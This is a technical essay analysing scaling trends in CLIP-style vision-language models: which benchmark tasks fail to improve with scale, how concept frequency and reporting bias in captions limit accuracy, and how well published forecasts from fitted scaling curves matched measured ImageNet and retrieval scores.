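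Longer training also improved some of Web-DINO's scores and worsened others. Going from 2 to 8 billion images raised the 7-billion-parameter model's question answering score by 1.4 points and its ImageNet probe accuracy by 0.5. But with a linear classifier on frozen features, its ADE20K score fell from 49.1 to 42.1, and its depth estimates also got worse. An encoder's ImageNet probe accuracy can therefore rise while its features become less useful for other tasks.

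The language model might also limit how much a better encoder can help. *NaViL* (2025) found that with a fixed language model, enlarging the image encoder brought smaller and smaller gains, while enlarging the language model kept lowering the loss. This evidence is indirect, because NaViL trains its encoder jointly with the language model rather than contrastively. Such a limit also can't fully explain CLIP's flat line, because other encoders scored higher with the same Llama model.

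Builders of such systems have mostly put their extra parameters into the language model. According to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), Gemma 3 uses the same frozen 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder in its 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions. Qwen3-VL's encoder grows only from 300 million to 400 million parameters as the language model grows. InternVL3.5 is an exception, with an encoder about twenty times larger in its two biggest versions. Research has tended to follow the same pattern. *What Transfers from Text to Vision* (2026), for example, varies the language model while keeping the image encoder frozen. Noise also complicates comparisons of encoders at this level, as in the PaliGemma tests by Wang and colleagues, where a clear difference on ImageNet almost disappeared.

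## Which downstream tasks do not follow the trend?

Most of the curves so far describe ImageNet, its variants and retrieval. Cherti and colleagues also published zero-shot scores for each of the 35 VTAB+ tasks. On about a third of them, accuracy falls with model size, moves erratically or stays near the level of guessing. The table shows a selection for the LAION-2B models. Chance is the expected score from picking classes at random. All the models saw 34 billion samples except g/14, which saw 13 billion.

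| Task | Chance | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 | g/14 | H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 75.5 | 76.8 | 83.4 | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| Car models | 0.5 | 86.2 | 88.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.9 | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.5 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| Country of a photograph (Country211) | 0.5 | 16.8 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 28.7 | 30.0 |
| Aircraft models | 1.0 | 24.1 | 27.0 | 36.9 | 37.8 | 42.8 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.0 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 54.9 | 69.0 | 72.9 |
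| House numbers (SVHN) | 10.0 | 43.5 | 51.4 | 46.3 | 60.3 | 56.1 |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 12.5 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 31.1 | 33.2 | 27.8 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 20.0 | 73.4 | 68.0 | 21.1 | 43.4 | 23.8 |
| Tumour tissue (PCAM) | 50.0 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Distance to nearest car (KITTI) | 25.0 | 27.1 | 17.2 | 22.9 | 14.6 | 11.1 |
| Orientation of a shape (dSprites) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
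| Camera elevation (SmallNORB) | 11.1 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 11.3 | 11.1 |

The first five tasks improve with every step from B/32 to H/14, though at very different rates. The scaling exponent with compute per sample is 0.23 for cars, 0.14 for CIFAR-100 and only 0.05 for Country211.

### What the 35-task average hides

The VTAB+ average rises from 50.7% for B/32 to 56.4% for H/14. Just over half of that net gain comes from ImageNet and its five shifted versions. Retinopathy lowers the average by 1.4 points, and excluding it would raise the gain from 5.7 points to 7.4.

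Eight of the 35 tasks stay close to chance: the last four in the table, a second task each from dSprites, SmallNORB and CLEVR, and DMLAB, a test of distances in a computer-generated maze. On these eight, B/32 averages 17.8% and H/14 averages 14.8%, while random guessing would average 16.3%. The eight tasks contribute 18.8 points to B/32's average error and 19.5 points to H/14's, while the contribution of the other 27 falls from 30.5 to 24.1 points. Nearly half of H/14's VTAB+ error comes from tasks on which accuracy has not improved with scale. These tasks would make a curve fitted to the average flatten early, even if every other task followed a perfect power law.

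The average can also rank models misleadingly. The g/14 model averages 56.5%, slightly above H/14, although H/14 is better on ImageNet and all five ImageNet variants. Without retinopathy, H/14 has the higher average by half a point.

### Class balance and wording

The fall in retinopathy accuracy from 73.4% to 23.8% is no evidence that larger models lost the ability to detect the disease, because B/32's high score doesn't show that it had this ability. About 73% of the photographs in this collection show healthy eyes, so a model that answered "healthy" every time would score about as well as B/32. If accuracy were averaged over the five grades of disease, such a model would score 20%, the same as guessing.

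Something similar may explain the KITTI scores. Random guessing on its 711 pictures would give 25%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. H/14's 11.1% is too far below that to be chance. The model probably assigns most pictures to distance descriptions that fit few of them. Different descriptions could change the same model's score a great deal.

Scores on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, can depend heavily on how the model is evaluated. Cherti and colleagues report 60.3% for g/14 on SVHN in one table and 39.3% in another, while its ImageNet score is 76.7% in both. They do not explain the difference, but the most likely cause is a change in prompts or class names. The 21-point gap is larger than the effect of model size on most tasks.

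MNIST accuracy is also sensitive to the training data. In the second set of scores, L/14 reaches 76.1% after 13 billion samples of LAION-400M but only 54.1% after 34 billion samples of LAION-2B. On LAION-400M, accuracy rises steadily with model size, so the dip at L/14 in the table above is not a general property of the architecture. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is about half a percentage point. Variation between identical training runs could be much larger, but no one measured it for this task.

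As with MNIST, the low scores on house numbers disappear after joint fine-tuning on eight tasks, when all ten models exceed 95%. Fine-tuning can improve both the image features and their match to the words, so the higher scores do not show which was lacking.

*UniBench* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) compared 59 vision-language models on 53 benchmarks and looked more closely at digits. None of the models matched the 99% accuracy that a simple two-layer network achieves on MNIST. Even when the correct digit only had to be among a model's top five guesses, accuracy barely reached 90%, against 50% for chance, so confusion between similar digits was not the main reason for the poor results. Prompts that described the images in detail did not close the gap.

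The team also checked whether digits were rare in the training data. Depending on the digit, between 1.2 million and 6 million LAION-400M captions contain it as a numeral, and between 100,000 and 1.8 million contain it as a word. Digits are therefore not scarce in the captions, but pictures of digits could still be rare, because a "3" in a caption will often belong to a price, a date or a product name.

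### How often a concept appears

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of rarity on a much larger scale. It took 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation sets, mostly class names and nouns in captions, and counted how often each one appeared in the training data.

To count how often each concept appeared, they first reduced caption words to their dictionary forms and searched for the concept, requiring every word of a multi-word name to be present. They then used an image-tagging model, RAM++, to find pictures that showed the concept, and counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the picture matched. Checking both matters because captions often describe something the picture doesn't show. The picture and caption had no concept in common in 36% of pairs in YFCC15M and 5% in LAION-400M.

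They then compared these counts with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models trained on four datasets, ranging from 3 million to 400 million pairs. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency f:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p + q\log_{10} f$$

where p and q depend on the model and dataset. Going from 100 to 1,000 matching pairs thus adds about as much accuracy as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Retrieval showed the same pattern.

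A frequent concept is also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which could produce the trend by itself. To check, Udandarao and colleagues took 200 million LAION pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell substantially, but frequency still predicted which concepts a model recognised best. The trend also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

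These controls make it hard to attribute the link between frequency and accuracy to near-copies, but they don't show how much accuracy on a concept would rise if one added examples of it. Rare concepts such as the wormsnake may be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as their resemblance to many related species. The plots also average accuracy across concepts of similar frequency, so a smooth line can hide wide variation between concepts.

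The rebalancing experiment by Liang and colleagues is more direct evidence, because it raised accuracy on rare categories by about ten points without new data. Those categories come from "Let It Wag!", a test of 130,000 hand-checked images that Udandarao and colleagues built from the 290 least frequent concepts in their datasets.

The "exponential data" in the title describes much the same diminishing returns as the scaling laws. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in data adds at most about as much accuracy as the one before, and usually less. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" was up to 20 points below accuracy on ImageNet, but among the high-capacity models it rose by 1.58 points for each point gained on ImageNet. A model with 25% error on ImageNet and 40% on rare concepts would show a ratio of 1.6 if both errors fell by the same proportion. Rare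 concepts therefore seem to follow a similar curve from a worse starting point, as the low but rising aircraft scores also suggest.

For these concepts, the total number of samples seen is a poor measure of useful training. If one pair in 10 million showed a particular bird and named it, LAION-400M would contain 40 such pairs, and a training run of 12.8 billion samples would repeat each of them 32 times. LAION-2B would contain about 230. Enlarging the crawl until it contained 4,000 would require 40 billion pairs in total, while a search for the bird's name would need to find only 3,960 pictures to add to the 40 in LAION-400M.

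Switching to another web dataset would probably not help much. Concept frequencies in LAION-400M correlated with those in the three smaller datasets at 0.63 to 0.76, even though the collection methods differed greatly. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of each dataset.

### What captions leave out

Some information is missing from captions because people rarely write it down, even when it is common in pictures. Captions rarely give the camera's elevation, for example, which may be why SmallNORB scores stay at chance. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias and explain it with Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which hold that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone might write "a cat and a dog" but rarely "a cat left of a dog", and would have no reason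 to mention an animal that isn't in the picture.

To measure the bias, they searched captions for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten, each linked to one of four kinds of reasoning. They then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, because a caption such as "jeans under $25" contains a spatial word but no spatial relation.

| LAION-2B captions | Contain a keyword | Estimated share with a real example |
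|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Counting | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Before and after | 0.9% | 0.2% |

These shares are small, but 0.1% of LAION-2B is still about 2.3 million pairs. MetaCLIP's models recognise ImageNet's classes well after training on at most 20,000 pairs per keyword. Rarity alone therefore does not explain why models fail to tell left from right.

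Kamath and colleagues offer two further reasons. First, a colour looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes with little in common, so learning from one example helps less with the others. Second, the contrastive loss gives a model little incentive to learn relations, because the model can usually pick the right caption from a batch by recognising the main objects, without using the words that describe how they are arranged. Training on more pairs of the same kind would not change that incentive.

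### Do the fitted lines show that scale cannot help?

Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models that varied in size, dataset and samples seen. In each test, the model chooses the caption that fits an image. They list these scores, in percent, for five model sizes.

| Test | Questions | Chance | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 | g/14 | H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (on, under, left, right) | 412 | 25.0 | 30.6 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 26.0 |
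| Counting from 2 to 10 | 507 | 11.1 | 43.4 | 48.1 | 64.1 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Negation | 800 | 25.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Before or after an event | 200 | 50.0 | 58.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 59.0 |

Across all 32 models, ImageNet error fell steeply as compute increased, but spatial and temporal error did not fall. Negation error fell very slightly, staying near 87%, and counting error fell more clearly. The paper concludes that reporting bias "cannot be mitigated with scale alone" and describes this as proved.

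Kamath and colleagues provide good evidence that scaling does not improve accuracy on spatial and temporal questions over the range they measured. Scores are close to chance and show no upward trend, and the differences between models are small compared with a sampling error of about 2 points on the spatial test and 3.5 on the temporal one. There is little reason to expect another tenfold increase in the same kind of training to help. But a flat trend near chance is weak evidence about a much larger increase, because ImageNet accuracy also barely improves while models are very small. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the scaling laws could fail at much higher scales, so their results do not seem to prove that scaling will never help.

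The negation result has a different explanation. Each question offers four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red". Three of them name attributes that the object has, so only the fourth is true. A model that ignores "not" picks a caption that names a visible attribute and is usually wrong, so the scores fall below chance. Kamath and colleagues confirmed that accuracy was about 100% minus the model's accuracy at recognising the attributes. Most of the 87% error comes from this one consistent mistake, so it isn't like the irreducible error in the fitted curves. A model that learned to interpret "not" could eliminate a large part of it at once.

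Counting error falls with scale at about the same rate as ImageNet error, so an argument from the fitted line that scale can't solve counting applies nearly as well to ImageNet. From B/32 to H/14, counting error falls from 56.6% to 40.0%, an exponent of 0.11 with compute per sample. The exponent for ImageNet between the same two models is 0.13, and the difference is well within the sampling error of a 507-question test. At these rates, cutting H/14's error to a quarter would take hundreds of thousands of times the compute for counting and tens of thousands of times for ImageNet. The team argues that reaching human performance on counting, which they put at zero error, would take several orders of magnitude more compute, but a plain power law never reaches zero on any task.

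The counting scores might also be too high. The test pictures came from LAION with captions that stated the number of objects, so the models may have seen them in training. On CLEVR's synthetic images, which the models are less likely to have seen, H/14 scores only 27.8%, but accuracy also rises from B/32 to L/14.

### Reasoning tests in *UniBench*

In *UniBench*, Al-Tahan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about scale from a wider range of tests. They varied the training data of a B/32 model by a factor of 1,000 and found large gains on most types of benchmark but little change on relations and reasoning. When they increased model size 11-fold, from 86 million to 1 billion parameters, performance improved by 3.41% on relations and reasoning and by 17.4% on the other types. They later expanded *UniBench* to 80 models and reached the same conclusion.

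The reasoning results are not fully independent of the 2022 scores, because five of the six datasets in this category (CLEVR, DMLAB, dSprites, KITTI and SmallNORB) also supply seven of the eight near-chance tasks in VTAB+. Several of them require estimating an angle or a distance, so a low score does not necessarily mean a failure of reasoning in the ordinary sense. *UniBench* also lists counting and scene recognition among the abilities that scale does not improve. But in Cherti and colleagues' scores, accuracy on the scene dataset SUN397 rises from 68.6% for B/32 to 75.2% for H/14, and counting improves too.

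In a typical test of relations, a model must decide whether a picture shows a brown horse and an orange cat or an orange horse and a brown cat. Both captions contain the same words, so recognising the objects is not enough. On Winoground, one of these benchmarks, the median model hardly exceeds chance.

### Other data and other objectives

If the contrastive loss rewards a model for ignoring relations, changing the loss should help. NegCLIP does this by adding hard negatives, which are wrong captions that resemble the right one, for example with words swapped. Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues found in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Does Not Improve Relational Understanding* that the right learning objective helped where scale did not. NegCLIP, with only a B/32 image encoder, did especially well on tests that scramble word order. BLIP, which adds losses for matching and captioning, did better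 on Winoground and on SugarCrepe, another test of relations, so NegCLIP's lead on the word-order tests comes partly from training on similar captions.

*What's left can't be right* (2023) argues that CLIP confuses left and right because distances in its vector space don't match differences in meaning. It argues that larger models and datasets can't fix this, but that targeted training can still improve accuracy on the task substantially. In other fine-tuning experiments, training CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negations raised accuracy on multiple-choice negation questions by 28%, but training on captions with spatial prepositions did not dramatically improve results on spatial tests.

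Kamath and colleagues tested whether people would supply the missing information if asked, by having annotators caption the same 100 pictures under different instructions. With the original MS-COCO instructions, 2% of captions contained a real negation and 2% described something before or after the moment shown. With instructions to include all four kinds of information, the shares rose to 52% and 44%.

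They could not afford to train a model from scratch on such captions, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a generative model that answers questions about images, on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. The 3.7-point advantage is about 19 questions, so the evidence is encouraging but rather thin, and LLaVA-1.5 is a different kind of model from CLIP.

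Results from generative models show that the tasks are learnable. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which takes its image features from OpenAI's CLIP L/14, scored 61.7% on the spatial test, while the OpenCLIP L/14 scored 28.4%. CLIP's features apparently contain spatial information that matching a single image vector with a single text vector doesn't use. Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, scored 98.3% on the spatial test and 85.8% on counting, but only 56.1% on negation.

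More recent measurements suggest that some tasks also depart from the trend in generative models. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with language networks of 1 to 72 billion parameters, using images of many sizes. It fitted a law in which error falls towards a floor, with separate terms for the size of the language network and the number of image tokens. The average floor was 15.5% for reasoning tasks and 7.3% for perception tasks. The median was 0.1% for both, the lowest value the fit allowed, so the averages reflect a minority of tasks with very high floors. The highest floor was 78%, for reasoning about scenes in aerial pictures.

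The paper also tracked accuracy on individual questions for each model series across sizes and image resolutions. In 31% of cases, average accuracy stayed below 20%, and the paper describes these questions as bound by a ceiling. The share was 42% for reasoning and 27% for perception, so most reasoning questions were not in this group. However, the definition partly guarantees that scale helped little on these questions, because a question that the small models got wrong and the large ones got right would average above 20% and fall into another group.

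## How well have predictions from these curves come true?

Most published forecasts for CLIP models have come within a percentage point of the measured accuracy, but all five in the table below were too high. The first three come from straight lines that Cherti and colleagues fitted to their 2022 runs, and the last two from bending curves that Nezhurina and colleagues fitted to runs on DataComp-1.4B. Scores are zero-shot ImageNet accuracy in percent, except in the third row. Brackets show 95% intervals where the team gave them.

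| Forecast | Best earlier score | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| g/14, 34 billion samples of LAION-2B | 78.0 | 79.1 | 78.4 |
| G/14, 34 billion samples of LAION-2B | 78.0 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| Same G/14, MS-COCO images, Recall@5 | 73.4 | 75.7 | 74.9 |
| CLIP L/14, 12.8 billion samples of DataComp-1.4B | 78.4 | 79.6 (78.8 to 80.4) | 79.2 |
| MaMMUT L/14, 12.8 billion samples of DataComp-1.4B | 79.4 | 82.0 (81.5 to 82.6) | 80.3 |

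The second column is the best score the team had already measured for the same kind of model. A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than assuming the next model will score the same as the last one. For g/14 and MaMMUT, that assumption would have been closer than the curve. The measured improvements were about 35% to 85% of the predicted ones.

None of these forecasts extrapolates far in compute. The g/14 run needed 1.5 times the compute of the largest run in its study, the two DataComp runs needed a little under twice as much, and a G/14 with 34 billion samples would need 2.8 times as much.

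### The longer g/14 run

Beaumont (2022), in *Large Scale OpenCLIP*, announced the first g/14, which had seen only about 12 billion samples, and wrote that a longer run would most likely follow the trend and beat H/14. LAION later did the longer run. Its model card, reproduced in PaddleNLP's *CLIP-ViT-g-14-laion2B-s34B-b88K*, gives 34.5 billion samples seen and 78.4% on ImageNet. OpenCLIP's list of models gives 78.5%, according to a reply to AlexWortega on LAION's model page.

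g/14 beat H/14, but by 0.4 or 0.5 points instead of the predicted 1.1. Two identical B/32 runs in the 2022 study differed by almost as much, so the result is weak evidence that the larger model is better at all. The new g/14 run also used a learning rate of 0.001, twice that of H/14 and the first g/14, and nobody has published a comparison showing whether this helped or hurt.

The miss may have a simpler cause. The 2022 line follows the best run at each level of compute, so its exponent of 0.11 reflects larger models as well as longer training. Going from 13 to 34 billion samples with the same model only lengthens training, which had a lower exponent. When L/14 went through the same increase on LAION-2B, its error fell by 7.8%, from 26.9% to 24.8%. The same proportional drop would take g/14 from 23.3% error to 21.5%, an accuracy of 78.5%. Using B/16's drop instead gives 78.2%, and B/32's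 gives 79.1%, though B/32's two runs had very different batch sizes. This method was chosen with the result already known, but it uses only numbers available in 2022.

The forecast also depends on which runs the line is fitted to. Fitting it to the best run at each of the nine distinct compute levels, instead of the best run in each bin, gives a slightly higher exponent, 0.114, and predicts 78.8% for g/14 and 80.2% for G/14. These forecasts differ from the binned ones by about 0.3 points.

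Cherti and colleagues gave no intervals. The scatter of the nine points around that second line implies a 95% prediction interval of roughly 77.2% to 80.3% for g/14 and 78.7% to 81.7% for G/14. This calculation is rough because it treats the nine points as equally reliable and assumes that the straight line is the right shape. Both results fall within these intervals, and g/14 could have scored below H/14 and still been within its interval.

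A line fitted without the two largest runs, to the seven levels ending at L/14 with 34 billion samples, predicts 77.5% for H/14 and 76.1% for the first g/14. They scored 78.0% and 76.7%, so the line was about half a point too low. Straight-line predictions for the next step up have therefore been too high in some cases and too low in others.

### G/14 and its changed recipe

LAION did not train G/14 in the way the 2022 forecast assumed, although that forecast missed by 0.4 points and looks like the best of the 2022 forecasts. Wortsman (2023), in *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*, describes two phases of training. In the first, LAION trained the model on 32 billion samples of LAION-2B with half of each image's patches removed at random, which roughly doubled the training speed. The model reached 79.07% accuracy at the end of this phase. In the second, three short runs continued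 from that model with complete images.

| Tuning run | Samples | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| First, on LAION-2B | 2 billion | 79.43 |
| Second, higher learning rate | 4 billion | 79.45 |
| Third, on a filtered subset of LAION-2B | 0.7 billion | 79.2 |
| Average of the three models' weights | | 80.1 |

The "39B" in the model's name is the total number of samples across all training phases. No single run trained on more than 36 billion. Averaging the weights produced a model that scored about 0.65 points higher than the best single model, and the runs used to fit the 2022 line did not include weight averaging.

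The forecast's accuracy depends on how one measures the amount of training. On the same 512 GPUs, each GPU processed 46.9 samples a second with half the patches and 20.4 with all of them. At those rates, the 32 billion samples with half the patches took as much training time as 13.9 billion complete samples would, and the whole recipe took as much as 20.6 billion would.

| Way of counting | Complete samples | Predicted ImageNet | Predicted MS-COCO |
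|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 34 billion | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Every sample counts fully | 39 billion | 80.8 | 75.9 |
| By training time | 20.6 billion | 79.4 | 74.7 |
| Measured | | 80.1 | 74.9 |

The model therefore scored 0.7 points below the forecast if every sample counts fully, and 0.7 points above it if samples are counted by training time. Training time probably exaggerates the saving from reduced samples, because the complete-image runs also had to use a slower method of assembling large batches. If a reduced sample counts as a little over half of a complete one, the ImageNet forecast is about 79.7%. For retrieval, the adjusted forecast is very close to the measured score.

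The ImageNet result is also not a neutral test of the line, because the team was trying to pass 80%. Wortsman reports that the first tuning run fell short, so the team tried two more. They stopped the third early because averaging its weights with those of the other two already passed the goal. Adjusting a model until it reaches a target near the forecast tends to make the forecast look good. Evaluation choices matter on a similar scale. Different prompts raised the same model to 80.3%, and larger test images, resized differently, raised it to 80.4%.

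### G/14 on other benchmarks

Wortsman also lists G/14's scores on 14 classification tests besides ImageNet. Nobody seems to have published forecasts for these, but we can make a simple one from the 2022 scores. For each test, we calculate how error falls with compute per sample between B/32 and H/14, both trained on LAION-2B for 34 billion samples seen. Applying the resulting exponent to the 2.8-fold increase in compute per sample from H/14 to G/14 gives the forecasts in the third column below.

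| Test | H/14 | Extrapolated | G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 73.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 66.6 | 69.8 | 68.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.7 | 74.3 | 73.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 59.2 | 66.3 | 69.3 |
| Country of a photograph | 30.0 | 33.7 | 33.8 |
| Car models | 93.5 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| Aircraft models | 42.8 | 47.6 | 49.7 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 56.1 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
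| Scenes (SUN397) | 75.2 | 77.0 | 74.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 72.9 | 74.4 | 71.6 |

Over all 15 tests, including ImageNet and three not shown, the extrapolation is off by 1.3 points on average. Assuming that G/14 would score the same as H/14 gives an average error of 3.2 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by 2.8 points and the extrapolation was off by 0.7. This is fairly strong evidence that the trends carry over to the next model size on many tasks, considering that each exponent is based on only two models.

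The largest prediction errors are on ImageNet-A, house numbers, digits and scenes, at 2.5 to 3.0 points each. Accuracy on digits and house numbers had already changed erratically with model size, so exponents for them were unreliable. The error on scenes is more surprising, because accuracy rose at every step from B/32 to L/14 and then stayed at about 75% in the larger models. An exponent calculated from the two ends of the range hides this plateau, but a forecaster who had looked at the intermediate models would have expected a smaller gain.

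### The four-parameter curve

For their forecasts, Nezhurina and colleagues chose a formula that meets three conditions: the error is always positive, always falls as compute rises, and approaches a fixed limit. The formula is

$$E(C) = A\,(C+B)^{-a} + E_\infty$$

where C is compute in GFLOPs. $E_\infty$ is the floor, and a is the scaling exponent for the part of the error above it. A sets the height of the curve. B keeps the curve flat at the left, where small models barely do better than chance.

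If the offset printed in the paper is a natural logarithm, B is about 97 million GFLOPs for CLIP on ImageNet. The formula then gives an error of 100.1% at zero compute, close to the 99.9% from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Reading the offset as a base-10 logarithm would put the error at zero compute at only 11.5%.

B hardly matters for large runs. At 10¹⁰ GFLOPs it adds 1% to C and changes the part of the error above the floor, $E_\infty$, by about 0.2%. A forecast at 10¹² GFLOPs therefore depends on A, a and $E_\infty$. These three are hard to separate because a higher floor with a larger exponent can produce almost the same curve as a lower floor with a smaller exponent over the measured range.

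The interval comes from a standard approximation. The team calculated how much the predicted error changes when each constant changes slightly, and wrote these sensitivities as a vector J. The fit also supplies a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how uncertain the constants are and how their errors go together. The variance of the prediction is then

$$\sigma^2 = J^{\top}\Sigma J$$

and the 95% interval extends about two σ on either side of the prediction. Besides assuming that the formula is right, the interval makes no allowance for the few tenths of a point by which a new training run would differ from the average run.

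### How often the intervals held

The team's held-out test used two compute thresholds, 2.5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs. The table shows the accuracies that the curve predicted, with and without a floor, for the runs above these thresholds.

| Run | Measured | Floor, lower threshold | Floor, higher threshold | No floor, lower threshold | No floor, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/16, 3.07 billion | 76.1 | 74.7 | | 76.9 | |
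| CLIP L/14, 3.07 billion | 76.6 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| CLIP H/14, 3.07 billion | 78.4 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| MaMMUT L/14, 1.28 billion | 74.9 | 74.3 | | 75.7 | |
| MaMMUT L/14, 3.07 billion | 78.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| MaMMUT H/14, 3.07 billion | 79.4 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 82.4 |

The curve with a floor gives ten predictions, and five of the measured scores fall outside their 95% intervals. Two more lie exactly on the edge. Accurate intervals would miss about one score in twenty. The ten comparisons share runs and fits, so they are not independent, but half is still far too many. Without a floor, all ten scores fall outside their intervals.

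Nezhurina and colleagues describe the accuracy of their held-out predictions as high. That is fair for the size of the errors, the largest of which is 1.4 points, but the intervals are too narrow to be taken literally.

For CLIP, all five predictions from the formula with a floor are too low, and all five from the formula without one are too high. The measured score lies between the two formulas' predictions in eight of the ten comparisons. Both exceptions involve MaMMUT's H/14, where even the formula with a floor predicted too high a score. The gap between the two predictions would have been a better guide to the uncertainty than either formula's own interval.

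Adding more runs to the fit made the predictions for CLIP more accurate. The error fell from 1.3 to 0.7 points for L/14 and from 1.1 to 0.5 for H/14. For MaMMUT there was no clear gain, since the prediction for L/14 improved by 0.4 points and the one for H/14 got worse by the same amount. Predictions from the formula without a floor barely improved, as one would expect if its shape is wrong.

### Did repetition cause the MaMMUT miss?

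After fitting their final curves, the team forecast the accuracy of the two L/14 models at 12.8 billion samples seen. Gadre and colleagues had already published CLIP's result, 79.2%, in 2023. The openMaMMUT model is the better test because the team trained it following the results of their scaling study. Its accuracy of 80.3% differed from the forecast by 1.7 points, about three times the distance from the forecast to the edge of its interval.

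Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repeated data. The curve describes training on mostly fresh data, whereas training on 12.8 billion samples requires about nine passes over DataComp-1.4B. They mention the same explanation for CLIP's shortfall of 0.4 points. But both models trained on the same dataset for the same number of passes, so repetition alone doesn't explain why one model's shortfall was four times the other's.

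CLIP may have fallen further relative to its fitted curve than its small miss suggests. Its L/14 run with 3.07 billion samples scored about 0.4 points above the curve, and the run with 12.8 billion scored 0.4 points below, a drop of a little under one point relative to the curve. MaMMUT's L/14 went from about 0.3 points above its curve to 1.7 below, a drop of two points. MaMMUT's miss was about four times CLIP's, but its drop was a little over twice as large, which still leaves a difference to explain.

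One possible reason is that repetition harms captioning more than contrastive training. In contrastive training, each pass puts an image in a new batch, so the model must distinguish its caption from a new set of wrong ones. In captioning, the model learns to write the same caption for the same image each time, which gives it more opportunity to memorise. The study did not test this explanation, and a different team trained the CLIP model with different settings.

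The other possibility is that MaMMUT's curve was too optimistic even for fresh data, and two results support this. The final curve gives about 80.5% for MaMMUT's H/14 with 3.07 billion samples, but the model scored 79.4% in a run that made only 2.2 passes over the data. The run was shorter than the team's estimate of the best length for its compute, which could explain some of the gap. But CLIP's H/14 run was also too short by the same kind of estimate, and its score was almost exactly on its curve.

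Second, another of the team's curves, which plots error against samples seen, correctly predicted MaMMUT's accuracy. For the compute budget of the 12.8-billion-sample model, it predicts 79.9%, with an interval of 79.5% to 80.4%, and the measured accuracy was 80.3%. This forecast also assumes little repetition, so repetition isn't needed to explain the result if one starts from this curve. The 1.7-point miss therefore depends at least partly on which curve one picks. The team compares the result only with the higher forecast.

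The data do not show how much each cause contributed. Training a MaMMUT L/14 on 12.8 billion samples with no more than three passes over the dataset would show this, but the team had no open dataset large enough.

MaMMUT beat CLIP, as predicted, but its measured lead for L/14 was 1.1 points rather than the predicted 2.4. The measured lead had been 1.8 points at 3.07 billion samples. The team had fewer runs for CoCa, another model that combines contrastive and captioning losses, and wrote that the uncertainty was too high to predict whether it would overtake CLIP at larger scale.

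### How much the formula matters further out

For the compute of a CLIP L/14 with 12.8 billion samples, the four-parameter curve gives an error of about 20.3% and has a slope of 0.103 on a log-log plot. The next table compares extrapolating from that point at a constant slope with following the fitted curve towards its 11.1% floor.

| Compute | Error if the slope stays the same | Error with an 11.1% floor |
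|---|---|---|
| L/14 with 12.8 billion samples | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| 10 times more | 16.0% | 16.6% |
| 100 times more | 12.6% | 14.3% |
| 1,000 times more | 10.0% | 13.0% |

After a tenfold increase, the two formulas differ by only 0.6 points. If single runs vary by about 0.3 points, one run at that scale would barely be enough to distinguish them, and a small change in the training recipe would hide the difference. The forecasts checked so far cover much smaller increases, so their success is weak evidence about which formula holds over a factor of 1,000.

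The difference is much larger for the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. Reaching 12% error takes about 165 times more compute with a constant slope and about 28,000 times more with the floor.

The floor itself depends heavily on the learning-rate schedule, as the fits by Nezhurina and colleagues show for retrieval as well as for ImageNet.

| Test | Floor, cosine schedule | Floor, constant learning rate |
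|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| MaMMUT, ImageNet | 7.6% | 19.8% |
| CLIP, MS-COCO image retrieval | 21.6% | 8.9% |
| MaMMUT, MS-COCO image retrieval | 21.2% | 24.9% |

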